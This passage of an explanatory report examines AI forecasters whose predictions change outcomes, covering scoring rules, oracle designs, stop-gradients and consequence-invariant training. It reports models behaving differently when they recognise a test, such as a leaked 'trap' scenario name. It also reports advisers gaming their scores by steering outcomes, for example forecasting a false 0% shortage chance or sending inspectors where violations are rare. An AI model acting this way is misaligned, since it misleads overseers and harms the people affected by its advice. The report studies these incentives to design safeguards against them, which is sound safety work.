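A model might give careful warnings because it has realised that someone is testing for them. In CausalGame, the software accidentally showed some models the hidden name of each scenario. The names included the word "trap", and one model worked out from the name alone that conditions would change before the final trial. The 13 affected models repeated the name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials. In those trials, the average survival rate was 18.5 points higher than after the researchers fixed the leak. The main results come from the corrected version.

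Subtler clues can have the same effect. In Yang and Wang's 30 original pairs, the stated load or speed alone was almost enough to identify the impossible problem, with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00. They generated new problems for the second study, which lowered the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.57, about the same as guessing. The designers of an influence test could run the same check by training a simple classifier on the wording of the cases. If the classifier can pick out the cases with a loop, a model may be responding to the phrase "our own inspectors" instead of the loop itself, and the designers should rewrite the cases so that both versions contain the same phrases.

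It is harder to rule out that a model recognises the whole situation as a test. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect this, so some leading models may have shown near-zero rates of bad behaviour because they recognised the test. One precaution is to place each case inside a long, ordinary task, with the sentence that creates the loop in a document the model has to consult anyway. Another is to compare the results with real use. Reviewers could take a random sample of an adviser's past answers, decide which involved a loop, and count how often the adviser gave a warning in those cases. If it warned in 80% of test cases but only 20% of comparable real ones, the test score would be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

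### Do warnings change decisions?

Even a correct influence warning is of little use if people ignore it. Such warnings might have no more effect than the written rationales in the pension experiment, which made no detectable difference. Researchers can test this in a field trial by giving everyone the same advice and adding the warning for a random half. Everyone still receives the recommendation, so the trial avoids the main objection to a holdout group.

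The trial should measure what people conclude from the next set of records, which is more informative than asking whether they found the warning helpful. Suppose 400 council officials receive the recommendation to make 150 visits to North and 50 to South. A month later they see the new totals, 45 for North and 5 for South. If 60% of the 200 who had no warning conclude that hygiene in North has become worse, compared with 45% of the 200 who had one, the warning has reduced the share making this mistake by 15 percentage points, give or take 10. Because officials in the same office will probably discuss the warning, the researchers may need to randomise whole offices.

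Such a trial could also measure whether false alarms make officials less responsive to correct warnings. Some offices could receive warnings only when there is a loop, while others receive them with every recommendation. If officials in the second group respond less to a correct warning after six months, the difference is the effect of the false alarms. The researchers should also check whether warnings discourage people from following good advice. An official who reads that the new division of visits will distort the counts might leave the visits as they are, even though North needs more of them.

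Like the sepsis alarms, an influence warning can look wrong because people acted on it. If the official keeps 100 visits in each district, inspectors will again find about 30 and 10 violations, not the 45 and 5 in the warning. The warning should be compared with what would have happened if the council had followed the recommendation. The simulator can calculate those counts. In a field trial, researchers would have to estimate them from the offices that followed the recommendation, adjusting for how those offices differed from the rest.

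## How could a model be trained to take account of its influence?

An adviser can't warn people about its influence unless it knows how they will respond. But in the petrol town, where each point in the announced chance of a shortage adds half a point to the real chance, an adviser could use the same knowledge to work out that announcing 0 gives the lowest expected error. Training that only improves a model's understanding of its influence could therefore make it easier for the model both to report that influence and to exploit it.

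Keeping a model ignorant of its influence does not prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that an AI without awareness of its own situation could still produce one, and the retrained radiotherapy model did so without representing its influence at all. The aim is to train a model that can describe its influence but has never been rewarded for using it.

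### Why honest scoring stops working

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text.

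In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest forecast scores best when forecasts influence outcomes. For any such rule, they can construct a case where exactly one forecast is self-consistent and outcomes respond weakly enough to forecasts for retraining to find it, but a false forecast scores better. If the way outcomes respond to forecasts were drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast would almost never be self-consistent, unless it gave some outcome a probability of zero.

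They also proved limits on how false the best-scoring forecast can be. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the limit reduces to

|θ − R(θ)| ≤ α|θ − ½|,

where α is the steepest slope of the reaction function R. When the petrol adviser announces 0, the limit is 25 percentage points and the actual gap is 20. The limit shrinks as influence weakens, but in simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the average gap was still about as large as moving 7 points of probability from one outcome to another. The researchers invented those responses, so the figure says little about the size of the error in real use.

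For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the gap as small as the developer likes. One such rule makes the penalty for a small error proportional to e^(Kθ) and leaves a gap of α/K. With K = 50, the petrol adviser scores best by announcing 42%, which makes the true chance 41%. But the penalty for the same small error is then about 4,000 times as large near 67% as near 50%, so a model trained this way might hardly learn to forecast the lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that achieves a very small gap has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

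### Hidden incentives to change the data

Training a model on a score that rewards steering doesn't always produce a model that steers, because some training algorithms don't respond to that reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with very small models.

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The right prediction was always zero for both. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. In another test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating reduced its current reward by half a point and increased its next reward by one point. The researchers set it to maximise only its current reward, so it should always have defected.

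Ordinary learning algorithms almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance to make later rounds easier. The performance measure hadn't changed, but selection favoured learners that had already improved their own conditions.

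Cooperation also arose without selection among learners. An algorithm called Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited current cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had produced.

Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's action went to another. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some settings with small populations.

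The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who liked what they saw used the site more. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. Among learners with accuracy above 60%, population-based training produced more change for the same accuracy. Users' interests always drifted somewhat in this simulation, and selection increased the drift.

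Later work draws warnings from this about how developers choose models. Suppose a company tries two petrol advisers in similar towns. One announces 40%, which is correct, and its expected squared error is 0.24. The other announces 10%, which changes the real chance to 25%, and its expected squared error is 0.21. If the company keeps the version with the lower error, it rewards steering, even if neither version learned anything from its own deployment.

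### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the reward by scoring a model only when its forecast has no influence. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. For each question, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. In the few cases where the answer is hidden, software scores the forecast against the outcome with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, people read the answer and the model scores zero regardless of the outcome. The model's best strategy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer, which in the petrol town is 20%.

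One test used a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the forecast. Training reduced the error to zero for forecasts that people didn't see, but not for published ones. For a company that would normally earn 6, the trained network forecast 6, and the company earned 7.8 once that forecast was published. The self-consistent forecast was 10.5, since the company would earn 10.5 if people saw it.

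This training is slow. If the software hides 1% of forecasts, developers need 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored forecasts, and the people who asked those 1,000 questions get no answer. They also mustn't ask another oracle the same question, because its answer could affect the outcome that the software uses to score the hidden forecast.

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, writing on the Alignment Forum, think users would probably ask again anyway, perhaps in different words. They also show how two companies' models could undo the method. Suppose the petrol town has two such advisers, and drivers respond to whichever forecast they can see. Each adviser assumes drivers will see only the other's forecast. Each forecast must then equal 20% plus half the other, so both advisers announce 40%, the figure that includes the drivers' response.

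*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the world model the system uses for planning. Users then get every answer, but the forecasts depend on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, people also see every answer, but the system must choose from a short list of permitted ones. This limits steering without removing the reward for it, so the design best suits questions whose right answer stays the same after people hear it.

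### Blocking the part of the signal that rewards steering

Developers could instead publish every forecast and discard the part of the training signal that comes from changing the outcome. Most models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. If announcing θ makes the probability of the event q = R(θ), the slope of the expected squared error is

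2(θ − q) + R′(θ)(1 − 2θ),

where R′(θ) is the slope of the reaction function. The term 2(θ − q) comes from misreporting the probability, and the rest comes from changing it. When the petrol adviser announces 40%, the misreporting term is zero and the other is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Following the whole slope therefore pushes the forecast down from 40% to 0, while following only the misreporting term leaves it where it is.

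Programmers call the operation that discards the other term a stop-gradient. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) shows that with a stop-gradient, the stable solutions are exactly the self-consistent forecasts. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same effect without special code, because the record contains only "shortage" or "no shortage", with no formula for how the forecast affected the outcome.

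Changing the algorithm can reintroduce the reward for steering. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, try different outputs and reinforce those that score well. They therefore also reinforce a forecast that scored well because it made the outcome easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson cite work by Krueger and colleagues for a less obvious route, in which developers search over training settings and keep those that give the lowest total error.

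If there are several self-consistent forecasts, as in the bank example, blocking the signal doesn't determine which one the model will reach.

### Changing the score

Boeken and colleagues looked for scores that reward correct forecasts directly. Ordinary scores can reward a false conditional forecast, even when forecasts affect the outcome only through the action. In the job-centre example, honest forecasts of 50% for course A and 25% for course B send people to A, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If the adviser instead announces 20% for A, people go to B and the expected error falls to 0.19. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules can't prevent this for every way a decision-maker might respond. With some responses, the scores even reward a false forecast for the action the decision-maker takes.

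One solution is to reward the adviser for results. If it gets a point whenever someone finds work, it averages 0.5 points with honest forecasts and 0.25 with the misleading ones. But a forecast of 90% for course A would score as well as the correct 50%, since both send people to A. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy, small enough that the adviser never gains by causing a worse decision. With a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − squared error), the adviser averages 0.65 points with the honest forecasts, 0.62 with the exaggerated ones and 0.41 with the misleading ones.

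This score does reward steering, but towards a result the job centre chose. It assumes that the centre always picks the course with the better forecast and knows the two courses differ by more than some minimum amount. It also does not reward accuracy about the course that nobody takes.

Another solution is to subtract the part of the error that steering can reduce. From the expected squared error, (q − θ)² + q(1 − q), that leaves only the first term. If the adviser announces θ in n comparable weeks and a fraction q̂ of them have shortages, an unbiased estimate of that term is

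(q̂ − θ)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1).

An adviser that announces a 0% chance of a shortage each week for 100 weeks and sees 20 shortages scores 0.038. One that announces 40% and sees 40 shortages scores −0.002, which is better because it is lower. Under ordinary squared error, the first adviser would score better. This method works even if people react directly to the forecast, as long as a correct forecast exists. But it needs at least two comparable outcomes for each forecast and action, and Boeken and colleagues have tested it only on synthetic data.

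If the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random, an older remedy is to divide each score by the probability of the action taken, as lenders can do with approved loans. This removes the advantage of steering people toward the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. Boeken and colleagues also mention Hudson's proposal to make several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, so that a forecaster that made the outcome easier to predict would help its rivals too.

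### Training that ignores the consequences of release

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a forecasting system whose training objective doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues that introduced the Predictor and Scaffold develops this into *consequence-invariant training*, which forbids developers to use the effects of a model's released answers to update that model or to choose it over another. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as keeping whichever version made the smallest errors after release, as the company with two petrol advisers did.

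The developers train on a fixed set of data and select versions by how well they fit it. They can record what happens after a release, but use those records only to train a later model. The design treats each released forecast as an intervention, so the later model could learn from the records how people respond. For example, it might learn that shortages followed 40% of announcements of "40%" and 20% of announcements of "0%". It could then predict for the council how announcements affect drivers, though training never rewarded it for announcing the number with the lowest error. Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to teaching a model about its influence without rewarding it for using that influence.

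The data also distinguish facts from claims. If a driver posts that a garage has run out of petrol, the data record that the driver said so, and the model has to estimate whether the garage had run out. Bengio and colleagues intend this to teach the model to explain what people say instead of imitating it, because imitation could also teach it people's goals and deceptions.

Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

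P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of training loss, before training has favoured some models over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because no training signal favours those errors. They don't prove either claim, so any reassurance from the theorem depends on the estimates of R and C.

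The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, harm from honest mistakes, or agents that developers build around the Predictor. It also doesn't cover interactions between Predictors, which can matter, as the example of the two petrol advisers shows. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has designed the data or the model's starting assumptions to cause harm. They list requirements for turning raw text into facts and claims, but don't have a finished method. Their design doesn't start from an existing language model, though they suggest that experiments with one could provide evidence.

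The rule may be hard to keep over several generations of models. If a company drops training methods whose advisers lose customers and keeps those whose advisers attract them, it is selecting by consequences even if each training run follows the rule.

### What the training data can't settle

A model may still steer outcomes after the reward for steering is removed. Hudson and Treutlein point out that historical data contain no cases in which the model's own forecast affected the outcome. A model that reports its true estimate and a model that picks the report with the best expected score will therefore behave identically in training, but they may differ after release. Suppose that announcing 80% makes an event 80% likely and announcing 30% makes it 30% likely. The model that maximises its score will choose 80%, because the expected squared error is 0.16 instead of 0.21, while the model that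 reports its true estimate has no reason to prefer either.

Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect training to produce the honest model. That model only has to estimate the probability, while the other must also work out which report would score best, an extra step that never helps in training. The argument is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from performance on the training data, because the two models perform the same there.

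They would prefer a model that ignores the consequences of its forecasts altogether, which they call *consequence-blind*, but they don't know how to train one reliably. Such a model also couldn't warn users about its own influence. A developer might still get this information indirectly by asking the model how drivers would respond if a trusted adviser announced a 40% chance of a shortage. Separate software could then turn the answer into a warning.

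### Teaching a model to recognise a feedback loop

Developers could teach a model to recognise feedback loops using labelled cases like the pairs in the restaurant-inspection test. The model would state the probability that a case contains a loop. Ordinary proper scoring rules work here because the model's answer can't change whether a written case has a loop. To check that the model hasn't just learned the wording, developers could train it on cases about inspections and lending, then test it on cases about hospitals.

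A simulator with several rounds could teach the size of the effect. The model would see the council's records, predict the next month's counts for a given division of visits, and then see the simulated result. As in the test, the model shouldn't choose the division. Suppose it did, and earned its reward for predicting the counts. If 30% of restaurants in North and 10% in South break the rules, and chance decides which ones the inspectors visit, the expected squared error with n of the 200 visits in North is

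0.21n + 0.09(200 − n) = 18 + 0.12n.

The recommended 150 visits to North give an error of 36. Sending every inspector to South halves the error to 18, because violations are rarer there and the count varies less. Training meant to teach the model about its influence would instead teach it to send inspectors where they are least needed.

Scoring each month separately wouldn't be a complete safeguard, since Q-learning failed Krueger and colleagues' test even though it was set to ignore future rewards. Developers would also have to avoid choosing between models by their total accuracy over a simulated year.

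Rewards for influence warnings need similar care. If a model earns b points for correctly warning of a loop and loses c points for a false alarm, it scores highest by warning whenever the probability of a loop is above c/(b + c). With a reward of 9 and a penalty of 1, it would warn above 10%. With equal amounts, it would warn only above 50%. Developers should give these rewards in simulated cases, because a model that earned points after release whenever its warnings came true could gain by recommending actions with large, easily predicted side effects.

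Adding examples of interventions may not be enough to teach a model what causes what. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small language models from scratch on numerical records from artificial worlds. In the test worlds, a hidden cause made two quantities move in opposite directions, although raising one raised the other. As Xun increased the share of interventional training data from zero to 100%, the models got the direction of the effect right in 50%, 30%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 40% of worlds. The predicted effects grew, but their direction still tended to follow the correlation in the records given with the question.

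Those records mattered more than the training mixture. Xun tested three models, all trained only on questions about interventions but with different records alongside the questions.

| Records shown with each question | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 of 50 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 of 50 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 of 50 | 5 | 4 |

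When Xun asked the question without showing the observations, the model trained on both kinds of record got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. Doubling the number of interventional records without removing the observations didn't help. The model had learned to use experimental results but relied on the correlation when it was given both. An adviser with a long log of ordinary patrols and the results of one small patrol experiment could make the same mistake, so it may help to ask about the experiment separately.

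Most of these models had only 26 million parameters. A version with about 930 million still reversed the causal direction in about 32% of worlds when it saw observations, compared with 6% otherwise. Current commercial models are far larger and learn from ordinary text, and the best did well on ACED's explicit causal questions. Xun's results therefore show that models can fail to learn causal direction from interventional data, but not that current commercial models would.

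### Comparing the approaches

The table compares what each method would do if it worked as intended.

| Method | What it rewards | Data it needs | The model's relation to its influence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select by accuracy after release | True forecasts and easier outcomes | Ordinary records | Has a reason to exploit it | Small simulated learners |
| Score unread forecasts | Accuracy when nobody reads the forecast | Outcomes of randomly hidden forecasts | Ignores it in its answers | One small network |
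| Block the signal | Fit to outcomes as they occurred | Ordinary records | No reward for exploiting it | Mathematical results |
| Pay for results and accuracy | Good decisions and a true forecast for the chosen action | A measure of results and a minimum gap between actions | Uses it for a stated goal | Mathematical results |
| Subtract the unavoidable error | Forecasts that match the resulting probability | Repeated outcomes for each forecast and action | No reward for making outcomes easier | Synthetic data |
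| Consequence-invariant training | Fit to a fixed set of data | Records that separate facts from claims | Can know it, with no direct reward for exploiting it | Mathematical argument |
| Labelled cases and simulators | Recognising loops and predicting their size | Cases with known answers | Knows it, but may still exploit it | Related test on small language models |

Only Xun's experiment trained language models, and it taught them causal direction, not how to recognize feedback loops. Language models' initial training on existing text already resembles blocking the signal, because the text is fixed before the model produces anything. But developers often train them further on human feedback, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them.

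A developer could combine these methods by using simulated cases to teach the model to recognize its influence, learning how people respond from records of earlier releases, and choosing between versions without using their accuracy after release. Simulated cases alone would not solve the original problem, because a model that predicts its influence well could also use it effectively.

### Is learning from real outcomes too useful to give up?

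Developers may object that reinforcement learning on real outcomes is too valuable to give up. An adviser that learns which treatments keep patients alive could find better treatments than its developers would, and a company that didn't train this way might lose customers to one that did.

Consequence-invariant training still lets developers use a hospital's results to train the next model. If the hospital assigned some of the advice at random, that model could also learn which advice helped. Training a new model this way is slower than updating one continuously, and patients could die because of the delay if a disease changes quickly.

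Another reply is that steering isn't always bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions and so prevents the crashes it predicts. Similarly, a hospital that rewards a model for patients' survival wants the model to influence survival. The danger is greater when the reward is easier to measure, such as clicks, users' approval or the accuracy of forecasts, because a model can improve these without helping anyone. Even a good reward doesn't make the model's forecasts honest, which is why the job centre needed a separate bonus for accuracy.

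These replies don't remove the commercial pressure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument doesn't show that the Predictor would forecast as well as its competitors; that claim depends on separate assumptions. They allow for a compromise in which a Predictor checks the actions of an agent trained in some other way. A hospital could let one model learn from patients' outcomes which treatment to recommend, and use a separate Predictor to forecast what each treatment would do. The agent would still have an incentive to influence its results, but doctors would judge its advice using the Predictor's forecasts instead of the agent's own.
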